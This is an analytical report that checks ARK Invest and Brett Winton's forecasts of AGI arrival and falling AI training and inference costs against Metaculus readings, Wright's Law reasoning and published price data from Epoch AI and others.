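# Brett Winton's and ARK Invest's forecasts of AGI and AI costs, checked against events

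## Who made the forecasts, and the two tools they used

ARK Invest is an American investment firm that Cathie Wood founded in 2014. It invests only in what it calls disruptive innovation, which in practice means artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, energy storage, gene sequencing and blockchains. Since 2022, the firm and its chief futurist, Brett Winton, have published several forecasts about AI. Some concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with broadly human-level ability across many tasks. Others estimate how fast AI gets cheaper and how much it affects economic growth. These forecasts can now be checked against more than four years of events.

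Winton joined ARK in February 2014, after working with Wood at the fund manager AllianceBernstein, according to BMO Global Asset Management's *Brett Winton*. As director of research, he was in charge of all the firm's forecasts, according to a profile from that time, Milken Institute's *Brett Winton*. On September 7, 2022, ARK Invest (2022) made him its first chief futurist and kept him on the investment committee of its venture arm. ARK's flagship fund had lost 56% since January, Chen (2022) reported in *Cathie Wood's Ark has a new plan*, and Eric Balchunas of Bloomberg Intelligence told Chen that "what Cathie is selling is the future." Winton was still chief futurist in October 2026, when EconoTimes' *Winton Sees Bitcoin (BTC) as a Hedge Amid AI Capital Demand* (2026) reported his views on Bitcoin.

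Most of the forecasts appeared in Big Ideas, the research report that ARK publishes at the start of each year. The tenth edition came out in January 2026, and ARK Invest (2026) said it was meant to identify the technologies reshaping the global economy for investors, business leaders and policymakers. In the same release, Winton said his team looks at "cost curves, adoption dynamics, and technological convergence". Hetzner (2023), in *ARK's Cathie Wood predicts these innovations will soar 40% in value*, pointed out that the report does not recommend which shares to buy. But ARK Invest does connect the research to its products. In the introduction to *Big Ideas 2023* (2023), it wrote that recent innovation had boosted its confidence in its own strategies.

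ARK sells funds that invest in the technologies it forecasts, including one with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Lange, 2026, *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund*). Bullish forecasts help sell these funds, so it makes sense to check the forecasts against records ARK did not compile, without assuming they are wrong.

### Metaculus and its two AGI questions

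Winton started his AGI forecast from the date predicted on Metaculus, which had been moving earlier, rather than from a model of the technology. Metaculus is a public website where volunteers post probability forecasts, and anyone can sign up, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. It is not a prediction market, because nobody buys or sells shares in an outcome.

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median of the individual forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. In an example from its user guide, Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. It drops to 60% when Cedar joins at 20%, then to 50% when Bailey withdraws. The community forecast has fallen 20 points, although nobody has changed their mind. A trend on a Metaculus chart can therefore come from changes in who is forecasting. The harder of the two AGI questions had 1,499 forecasters at one reading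 and about 1,900 on a Metaculus listing from 2026.

For a question about a date, each forecaster on Metaculus draws a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. The site merges the curves into one and displays its median and its quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). When 1,499 forecasters had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 4, 2030, and the quartiles were October 10, 2026 and April 18, 2038. The crowd thus saw one chance in four that the system would arrive before October 2026 and one in four that it would arrive after April 2038, including 1.7% on dates beyond 2199. The middle half of the forecast spans eleven and a half years, which the median alone doesn't show.

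Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for its community forecast on questions that resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. That record is respectable, but it comes from questions that had answers by 2021, unlike an AGI question that may stay open until December 2199. According to the site's guide, individual errors cancel only if the whole group does not lean the same way. People who follow AI read much the same news, so a shared lean seems quite possible here.

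Then there is the matter of what the crowd is forecasting. The strong AGI question opened in August 2020, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of it on a play-money prediction market, has the full text. One system must do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask hard questions and try to unmask the machine.
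- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, when it has suitable robotic hardware and instructions that a human could read.
- Average at least 90% on the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues known as MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, with at least 75% in every one of them.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming tasks, with a single attempt at each.

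The "one system" condition rules out a bundle of specialist programs. The system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the car.

The question's wording has changed. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves a copy from February 2026 in which the MMLU test requires only the 90% average and no longer the 75% minimum for each subject. This loosens the test only slightly, since the average was probably the harder requirement, but early and late forecasts of the date refer to slightly different events.

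A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a confident and credible statement from the developers or a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts. A company could therefore settle it without letting outsiders run the four tests. The date that counts is the day somebody first describes the system in public, even if the judgment comes later, so the answer could be a date already in the past.

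Anthony (2020) opened the older, weak AGI question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. Like the strong question, it requires a single system, but a typical college-educated person could easily pass its original tests, whereas the strong question's tests need only be within the reach of some humans. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. It must score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to. It must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms. None of the tests involves a robot. The training data may include fewer than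 ten SAT exams, a condition that a model trained on much of the public web could fail regardless of its mathematical ability.

Neither Metaculus question measures whether AI can do most jobs, which is what people tend to think of when they hear "AGI by such a date." A system could assemble the model Ferrari, fool the judges and pass the exams, yet be unable to run an accounts department for a month. Another could do nearly all of a company's office work but fail the test because it cannot handle the model's small screws.

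### Wright's Law

ARK's cost forecasts lean on a rule about production that the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936. Under Wright's Law, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. As a formula:

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Replacing x with 2x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Each doubling of x therefore cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), which engineers call the learning rate.

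Suppose the first unit costs $100 and the learning rate is 20%, which makes b about 0.32. The second unit costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth $51.20. By unit 1,024, after ten doublings, the cost is about $10.74. The first doubling took one extra unit and the tenth took 512, so each further 20% drop requires making as many units as have been made so far.

ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* uses a slightly different version, Y = aX^b, where b is negative and Y is the average cost of all units so far instead of the cost of the latest one. Both versions give the same percentage fall per doubling, at least once production is large, but the average is higher than the latest unit's cost because it includes the expensive early units.

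The learning rate has to come from data, and it varies a lot between technologies. ARK Invest cites 15% for the early airplanes that Wright studied. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives 20% for solar panels, a rate that has held for more than four decades. For batteries, ARK Invest (2024) used 28%. After ten doublings, these rates leave about 20%, 11% and 4% of the original cost, so a modest error in the learning rate leads to a large error in the forecast cost after enough doublings.

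Moore's Law, the better-known rule, ties progress to time, regardless of how many chips are made. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Wright's Law ties cost to cumulative production, so a forecaster who wants a date must also forecast how fast production will grow. With a 20% learning rate, costs fall 20% a year if cumulative production doubles every year, and 36% a year if it doubles every six months. RethinkX, a research group that studies technological disruption, notes that the two laws produce the same curve when production grows at a steady exponential rate. They produce different curves when production speeds up or stalls.

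This makes it hard to say whether production itself drives costs down. Cheaper goods also sell more, so falling costs could be driving production instead. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the needs of the war rather than on prices. Our World in Data takes their result as proof that experience drove the fall in prices. RethinkX gives a more measured account, in which growing production explained about half of the decline and other factors that changed over time explained the rest. If that split holds elsewhere, a forecast that attributes the whole decline to production will look accurate while production is booming and go wrong afterwards.

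Most technologies do not follow Wright's law. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among the exceptions. Computers do follow it, which is encouraging for ARK, but with AI it is unclear what to count as a unit. In its work on AI chips, ARK Invest counted "relative units of compute", measured against an Nvidia chip from 2014. A chip with ten times the performance counts as ten units, so better designs show up as more production. That choice is defensible because customers pay for computation. But it combines making more of a product with inventing a better one, which Wright kept separate, and the learning rate depends on the choice of unit.

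### What counts as right

Forecasts that include probabilities can be graded with a scoring rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as a function that turns a prediction and an outcome into a number. ARK mostly publishes single figures without probabilities, so this report has to judge its forecasts more crudely.

Once its deadline has passed, a forecast is either right or wrong by the definition it used. The strong AGI question requires a machine to assemble a model car, so a machine that never does this doesn't make a forecast on that question right, even if it impresses everyone. The direction of a miss is also worth recording, because a cost forecast that was too cautious is a different failure from one that was too bold.

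Many of ARK's forecasts are for dates around 2030. Even before a forecast comes due, progress can be ahead of or behind the path it implies. For anything that compounds, that path is a curve. If a cost is forecast to fall a hundredfold in ten years, it should fall about 37% a year, which makes a tenfold fall after five years. A straight line would have the cost only halved by then, so almost any decent progress would look far ahead of schedule. Progress that is ahead of the path can still stall, so it doesn't prove the forecast right.

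Some forecasts are too vague to score because they lack a date or a measure or leave a key term open. Metaculus has the same problem and annuls a question when "reality is clear but the question is not." ARK's claims about what "could" happen are harder to judge. Read literally, a claim that something could happen by 2030 can't be proved wrong by any outcome, and the small print in ARK Invest (2024) also warns that forecasts "cannot be relied upon." It is still fair to score a "could" claim as a forecast when it comes with a number and a date, because ARK puts these figures in its headlines and charts, and readers take them as what the firm expects.

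## How Winton extrapolated the Metaculus AGI date, and what the date did next

In May 2022, Winton posted on Twitter that the estimated time to AGI had fallen by 60% to 70% in two months. Cathie Wood replied on May 22 with a forecast of what AGI would do to economic growth, and The Deep Dive's *Another Wrong Call in the Making* (2022) reported the exchange and the mockery that followed. The percentages come from TipRanks' *Cathie Wood Trolled for Her Tweet on General AI*, which attributed the fall to "chaotic macroeconomic conditions." That explanation makes little sense, since neither inflation nor a falling stock market brings AGI closer.

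New AI results are a more likely reason. On April 12, Leong (2022) noted in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the Metaculus date had moved up by six years, to 2036, and guessed that recent papers were behind it. A month later DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could perform 604 tasks, including holding a conversation and playing Atari games. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, wrote that "the game is over" and that only scale remained. The Deep Dive also reported that when asked how far AI was from passing a real Turing test, de Freitas answered "far still."

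Leong's figures may explain Winton's percentages. Measured from the spring of 2022, moving the date from 2042 to 2036 cuts the wait for AGI from 20 years to 14, or by 30%. A cut of 60% to 70% would leave six to eight years, so AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2030. Leong's wording matches an older title of the weak AGI question, so Winton may have been following that question, the easier of the two.

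Two months of data is also too little to establish a trend. If a seven-year wait kept shrinking by 65% every two months, it would be less than a week long after a year. Winton had a longer series by 2024.

### The Big Ideas 2024 chart

The chart appears in Winton's section of ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024), under the heading "AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated." It plots years to AGI, measured from the day of each forecast to the median arrival date forecast that day. The vertical axis is logarithmic and runs from 1 to 100 years. The horizontal axis runs from 2019 to 2030, but the Metaculus data end on January 3, 2024.

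ARK started from an average forecast of 80 years to AGI, made before OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in 2020. The later labels are 50, 34, 18 and 8 years. Alongside them ARK marked the announcement of GPT-3, Google's demonstration of its conversational system LaMDA 2, and the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The pairing suggests that each release surprised the forecasters and made them move their date. That is plausible, although anyone who picks the releases afterwards can usually find one near a drop in the forecast.

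ARK continued the series with two projections. In the first, labelled "If forecast is well-tuned," the crowd has the date about right, so the gap shrinks by one year per year and the arrival date stays around January 2032. In the second, labelled "If forecast error continues," the gap keeps shrinking at its past pace. ARK printed no arrival year beside either line.

The 80-year starting point is ARK's estimate of how the crowd would have answered, before GPT-3, a question that did not exist yet. The strong AGI question opened in August 2020, almost three months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. According to a note under the chart, ARK derived some of its lines from forecasts for "a weaker benchmark," presumably the weak AGI question, which had been open since January 2020.

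### Working out the steeper line

The following arithmetic is a reconstruction from ARK's labels and not ARK's own calculation. A fall from 80 years to 8 is a factor of ten, or about 3.32 halvings. Spread over the four years to January 2024, that is one halving every 14.4 months or so. If t is the number of months since January 2024, the projected gap in years is:

G(t) = 8 · 2^(−t/14.4)

By late October 2026, almost 34 months later, the formula puts AGI about 1.6 years away, while a well-tuned forecast would put it 5.2 years away. The doubtful 80-year figure has little effect on this result. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers advice organisation, gives a Metaculus median of 50 years away in 2020. If the extrapolation starts from 50 years in the month the strong question opened, the halving time is about 15 months and the formula puts AGI 1.7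 years away.

The choice of curve matters far more. On an ordinary axis, a straight line from 80 years to 8 loses 18 years of waiting per year and hits zero in June 2024. On ARK's logarithmic axis the straight line is an exponential, which never reaches zero at all. To get an arrival date from it, somebody has to decide how small a gap counts as arrival:

| Gap that counts as arrival | Date when the steeper line reaches it |
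|---|---|
| One year | August 2027 |
| Six months | October 2028 |
| One month | December 2031 |

With the last threshold, the supposedly aggressive projection gives almost the same date as the well-tuned one.

A less arbitrary way to read the line is to add the remaining gap to the calendar date, which gives the arrival date the crowd would be forecasting. At a gap of 8 years, the formula has the gap shrinking by 4.6 years per year, so the forecast date moves 3.6 years earlier each year. The shrinkage slows as the gap gets smaller. Below about 1.7 years, the gap shrinks by less than a year per year, and the forecast date starts to move later. In this reconstruction, that happens in the late summer of 2026, when the crowd would be forecasting May 2028. That is the earliest date the steeper line ever implies, and probably the fairest single date to test it against.

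### What the crowd's date did

The steeper line implies a prediction about the crowd as well as about AGI, that the Metaculus gap would keep halving. The table compares that prediction with medians from the strong question's Metaculus listings in December 2024, February 2025, October 2025 and October 2026, and from the copy that Longterm Wiki saved on March 15, 2026. The last two columns come from the reconstruction.

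| Date of reading | Median arrival date | Years to AGI | If well-tuned | If error continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 4.2 |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

After the first year, the well-tuned line was almost exactly right. Two months later, in February 2025, the median had dropped by 21 months and the steeper line was closer. By October 2025, the median date was more years away than it had been in December 2024. 80,000 Hours recorded a similar shift in February 2026, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, both two years later than a year before. The median then moved earlier again, to November 2030.

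The crowd's date did not keep falling along the steeper line. In October 2026, that line's date was about two and a half years earlier than the crowd's, and the well-tuned line's date was a little over one year later. The crowd's date had moved earlier since January 2024, as Winton expected, but only by about 14 months.

The October figures may be out of date. Metaculus had displayed the same ones in July, which is odd for a live forecast with about 1,900 participants. The October listing also put the lower quartile for the weak question at September 23, 2026, which was already a month past. This could happen if forecasters never returned to update their predictions, or if the page had stopped updating. If the reading dates from July, little changes, because the gap is 4.3 years against projections of 5.5 and 1.9. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity*, a collection of AGI predictions, gives 2033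 as the Metaculus date for August 2026. This looks like an older figure, since it fits the readings from the previous winter.

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the lower quartile of Metaculus forecasts for AGI moved about half a year earlier, from October 2028 to March 2028. The upper quartile moved almost nine years earlier, from June 2045 to October 2036. Most of the change came from people giving up on late dates rather than moving to very early ones. Even so, the lower quartile is now two months before the May 2028 date from the steeper line, so Metaculus gave AGI a slightly better than one in four chance of arriving by then.

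The weak AGI question fits a shrinking gap even less well, because its median was two years away at three successive readings. In December 2024, when Metaculus had 1,554 forecasts, the median was December 2026. It was October 2027 in October 2025 and June 2028 in June 2026. Only the latest reading, September 2027, broke the pattern.

### Whether AGI has arrived

The steeper line could still be right about when AGI arrives, even though the crowd's forecast never followed it. If a qualifying system appears in the spring of 2028, the line will have given the correct date, and the date the crowd forecast will have been too late for most of the decade.

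Both Metaculus questions were still open in October 2026. This doesn't prove that AGI hadn't arrived, because the rules allow the questions to resolve to a past date, but the heads of two leading AI developers also said it hadn't. According to Dilmegani, Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2026 that the company was "not quite yet" at AGI and expected to have it internally by the end of the year. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work and doesn't include the model car test. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI matching the brain's cognitive abilities was two to three years away, having earlier given even odds that it would arrive by 2030. Both of ARK's lines are still undecided as forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

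### Why a good forecast should not have a trend

Extrapolating a forecast is a peculiar thing to do. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2030 and thinks that next year's news is equally likely to be good or bad. Good news would raise the figure to 60% and bad news would lower it to 20%. The average of the two is 40%, which is where the forecast already stands. If the forecaster expected the average to be 55%, the right response would be to say 55% today. In symbols, where P(t) is the probability at time t:

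P(today) = expected value of P(next year)

Changes in a well-calibrated probability should therefore be unpredictable, and anyone who can predict the next change has found an error in the forecast. This is why ARK's label mentions "forecast error". The steeper line only makes sense if the crowd continues to underreact to news, by about the same proportion each time.

The rule is strict for probabilities but looser for medians. If a technology has a 29% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, the median wait is always two years. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would say "two years" in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the forecast date would keep moving later until the technology arrived. The weak question behaved very much like this. With no news except the passage of time, a median date should tend to move later, so a move to an earlier date is more striking and a move to a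 later one isn't necessarily a mistake.

A long run of revisions in one direction is reason to suspect bias. *Shortening Timelines*, a post whose author had moved the date for even odds of AGI from the 2040s to the 2030s, mentions repeated updates in the same direction as a sign that the estimates "may be biased." But such a run doesn't prove bias, because if AGI really is coming early, honest forecasters will mostly get news that moves their dates earlier.

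### Evidence that forecasters underreact

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that many forecasters underreacted. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among the slowest. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

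In August 2025, for example, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. This was more bullish than most forecasts, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd put many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one because it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but if most forecasters do it while progress continues at the faster rate, their dates will keep moving in the same direction for some time.

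Some forecasts missed by much more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, supplies a second case. It builds models of AI research instead of extrapolating opinion, and it shortened its forecasts three times in 2026:

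- In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made only a slight change, also towards earlier dates.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved sharply. All of them now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

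The November change came mainly from an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI itself, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given under a 4% chance of an acceleration at least that large by November. METR's range for the overall speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, so much of the change depends on an uncertain estimate. Still, the news surprised people who study AI timelines professionally, and in the direction Winton would have predicted. It also came after the latest Metaculus reading, so that reading does not reflect it.

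### Why the trend may not carry over

Forecasters don't always underreact, though. Todd had corrected the trend-splitting error by the end of 2025, and the forecasts improved. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, they forecast 1.1 and the score was 1.13. They underestimated performance on cybersecurity problems (62% forecast, 82% actual) and overestimated it on fixing real software bugs (88% forecast, 80.9% actual). Their clearest underestimate was the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they forecast at $16 billion a year and which reached $30.4 billion.

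The people in that survey followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus also draws people who are unusually interested in AI. If so, the Metaculus AGI forecasters are probably more like Epoch AI's respondents than Todd's superforecasters, and their forecast has less error left to extrapolate.

The history of the date supports the same conclusion. The date moved gradually later during 2021, then much earlier in 2022. In 2025 it moved later again, by 38 months between February and October, which is far more than eight months of waiting would add in the constant-chance example. AI was beating Todd's forecasts on several benchmarks at the time, so a crowd that always underreacted to AI progress should have been moving its date earlier.

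Newcomers may account for part of the rise. The strong question had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 in October, an increase of a fifth. If the new forecasters were more sceptical than the existing ones, that alone would have moved the median. Forecasts can differ greatly between groups. 80,000 Hours reports that superforecasters who answered a question with the same definition of AGI in 2022 gave it a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. In January 2026, according to Dilmegani, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2041, though not necessarily for the same kind of AGI. Winton's method would produce quite different lines from these groups' forecasts, and it includes no rule for choosing which group to start from.

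Finally, the requirement that a robot assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari may be pushing back the forecast date for the strong question. 80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict in requiring robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI, and too lax in not requiring long independent projects or new scientific ideas. Systems that solve 94% of FrontierMath would probably pass the exam and programming tests. That mostly leaves the adversarial Turing test and the model assembly, and faster progress in mathematics or coding would not necessarily help much with the assembly. The medians for the strong and weak questions were more than five and a half years apart in October 2025 and a little over three years apart in October 2026. Robotics cannot explain the whole gap, because the two sets of tests also differ in other ways.

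## ARK's forecasts of falling AI costs against recorded prices

ARK's cost forecasts are easier to check than Winton's AGI forecast because AI companies publish their prices. The forecasts cover two kinds of cost. Fixed-performance training cost is the cost, at a given date, of training a model that matches an older one such as GPT-3. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model, usually quoted per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

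### ARK's rates for training

In May 2020, ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* forecast that the cost of training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, would fall to $1 by the end of the year. The cost had fallen from about $1,000 in 2017 to about $10 in 2019, or about 90% a year, and the forecast implied the same rate for 2020.

ARK later forecast slower declines. In the thread announcing Big Ideas 2022, ARK Invest forecast that the cost of training a neural network would halve every nine months through 2030, or fall about 60% a year, with hardware and software each contributing about half. A year later, it reported a 70% yearly decline. It cited the cost of training a model to GPT-3's level, which had dropped from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022. In the notes to a podcast episode, ARK extended the 70% rate through 2030.

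In Big Ideas 2024, ARK Invest raised the rate to 75%, again through 2030. It expected hardware costs to fall 53% a year and better algorithms to cut training costs by a further 47%, which together would leave about 25% of the cost (0.47 × 0.53). ARK has kept the 75% figure since then. Frank Downing, a research director at ARK, repeated it in January 2025 in *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve, & More*, a newsletter with Sam Korus. ARK used it again in March 2026, according to ForkLog's *ARK Invest sees AI‑infrastructure outlays hitting $1.5trn by 2030*.

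The table shows the cost of GPT-3-level training that each rate implies. The dollar figures for 2026 and 2030 are calculated from ARK's rates; ARK did not publish them.

| Forecast | Yearly fall | Starting point | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | $4.6 million in 2020 | $18,000 | $450 |
| 2023 | 70% | $450,000 in 2022 | $3,600 | $30 |
| 2024 | 75% | $450,000 in 2022 | $1,800 | $7 |

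Another ARK estimate can be used to check the 2030 figures. In 2023, ARK Invest estimated that a model with 57 times GPT-3's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and 720 times its training text would cost $17 billion to train then and $600,000 by 2030. Training computation is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so this model would need about 41,000 times as much as GPT-3. Dividing $600,000 by 41,000 gives a cost of about $15 to train GPT-3 in 2030, which falls between the last two rows.

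### Checking the training forecasts

ResNet-50 makes a clean comparison because the model stays the same, and ARK took the costs from a public Stanford benchmark. The *'experience curve' directory* on gwern.net lists a separate result from 2018, in which Howard reported training on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, in three hours for $25. That cost falls between ARK's figures. If the runs are comparable, the cost fell about 40-fold in the first year and only 2.5-fold in the second, so the decline may have been slowing when ARK forecast another tenfold drop.

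The record for GPT-3 is less certain, partly because sources disagree on what the original model cost. ARK used $4.6 million, but VentureBeat cited a reported $12 million. With the higher figure, the drop to $450,000 would be 81% a year instead of 69%.

Epoch AI (2026) provides outside evidence on the hardware half of the forecast. It finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. A unit of computation therefore became about 30% cheaper each year, well short of ARK's 53%. If hardware improves at this slower rate and ARK is right about software, training costs fall 63% a year. GPT-3-level training would then cost about $8,500 in 2026, closer to ARK's 2022 forecast than to its steeper 2024 one. However, another Epoch AI series shows spending on large models growing 2.4-fold a year. Combined with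 the same fivefold growth in computation, that would make the annual decline in hardware costs 52%, almost exactly ARK's figure, but the two growth rates may not cover the same models and years.

The cost of training GPT-3 can also be estimated from chip prices. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or 3.15 × 10²³ in total. In *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (2022), Downing put the speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip that year, at two quadrillion operations a second and its cost over three years, including power and cooling, at $34,452, or $1.31 an hour. If training uses 40% of that peak speed, repeating GPT-3's original computation takes about 109,000 chip-hours and costs around $140,000.

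Newer chips reduce that further. On small models, Nvidia's B200 produces about three times as many tokens per dollar as the H100, according to *ARK Big Ideas 2026* (Downing and Soja, 2026), which took its figures partly from the InferenceMAX benchmark. If training improved by as much, it would cost about $50,000. Better algorithms would then have to cut the computation 28-fold in the six years since GPT-3 to reach the $1,800 in the table. That is 43% a year, which is within ARK's software rate of 47%.

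So the implied costs for 2026 are plausible, but both calculations depend on ARK's figure for software, which has the least outside support. ARK's evidence includes an eightfold software gain on ResNet-50 over roughly three years, equivalent to costs falling about 50% a year. It also includes one-time improvements such as FlashAttention 2, which speeds up training 2.8-fold. A 2026 training run that matched GPT-3's scores at a known cost would be a much better test.

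### Checking the inference figures

In Big Ideas 2024, ARK Invest estimated from OpenAI's prices that inference costs were falling about 86% a year. It also showed a 92% rate for GPT-4, calculated from two prices less than eight months apart. Downing used 90% in January 2025, and by March 2026 ARK's figure was 95% for models that score above 50% on benchmarks. Annual falls of 86%, 90% and 95% make running a model about 7, 10 and 20 times cheaper each year, respectively.

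The best outside comparison is Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold a year on average, or about 92%, with declines ranging from 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. By that measure, the forecast of an 86% annual fall was too cautious, 90% was close, and 95% was faster than average but not outlandish.

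The price also fell fastest when a level of performance was new. It dropped at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

That pattern helps explain the most dramatic figure in Big Ideas 2026, where Downing and Soja reported that, by some measures, inference costs had fallen more than 99% in a year. Their chart starts at $28.90 per million tokens with o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The cheapest model above the same score later cost $0.10, a 289-fold drop, but the starting point was the launch price of a new ability. Another series in the same report, which Metatrends' *Big Ideas 2026* describes as software costs, fell 91%, from $3.50 to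 $0.32.

A slowing decline affects forecasts that assume a constant rate, though sometimes only slightly. In January 2025, Downing noted that OpenAI's o3 needed thousands of dollars of computation to solve one problem on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. Downing wrote that at a 90% yearly decline, such costs "should drop to pennies," but didn't give a date. At that rate, going from $3,000 to 3 cents takes five years. It takes a little over five and a half under Epoch's pattern, if the decline slows evenly over two years and then holds at 4.7-fold a year. The difference is small because the fast start makes up for most of the later slowdown.

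Other researchers estimate slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another, so a forecaster can support very different rates by choosing a different benchmark.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality using benchmark scores. Over 2025 and 2026, the adjusted price fell about 52% a year (0.73 log points). When Zhu followed the same models over time, as statistical agencies do for software, the price fell only about 10% a year.

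Part of the gap with Epoch probably arises because Epoch tracks the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. A customer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model sees a decline close to Epoch's, while one who never switches sees something closer to 10%. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the yearly decline by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the total.

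Zhu also found that the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. This finding is more awkward for ARK than the other, because ARK's 2026 chart uses prices per million tokens, and a company's bill could stay flat while the charted price drops 99%. Epoch's measure avoids this problem by pricing each benchmark question, including all the tokens used to answer it. But an office task, unlike a benchmark question, may need retries and a person to check the result.

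These are all prices, whereas ARK forecasts costs. In a comment under Epoch's article, Nils H. Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so part of the decline may come from investors subsidising customers. Subsidies could distort the rate for a while, but they can't explain several years of decline. A company that went from charging full cost to charging a tenth of it would cut its price tenfold once, which is less than the decline Epoch measured in one year.

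### Why leading models cost more to train

Epoch AI published *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* on January 31, 2023, the same day as ARK's Big Ideas 2023. The paper estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022 and found that it had risen about threefold a year. This seems to contradict ARK's report, which put the fall in training costs at 70%.

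ARK's falling costs and Epoch's rising costs can both be right, because ARK holds performance fixed and Epoch follows new models as they get bigger. AI companies rarely use the savings to train another GPT-3. They use more chips and train for longer to get a better model. Suppose the cost of a given result falls 75% a year while a company's training budget grows 3.5-fold a year, the rate in Epoch's latest figures. The company then spends more each year and gets 14 times as much training as the year before.

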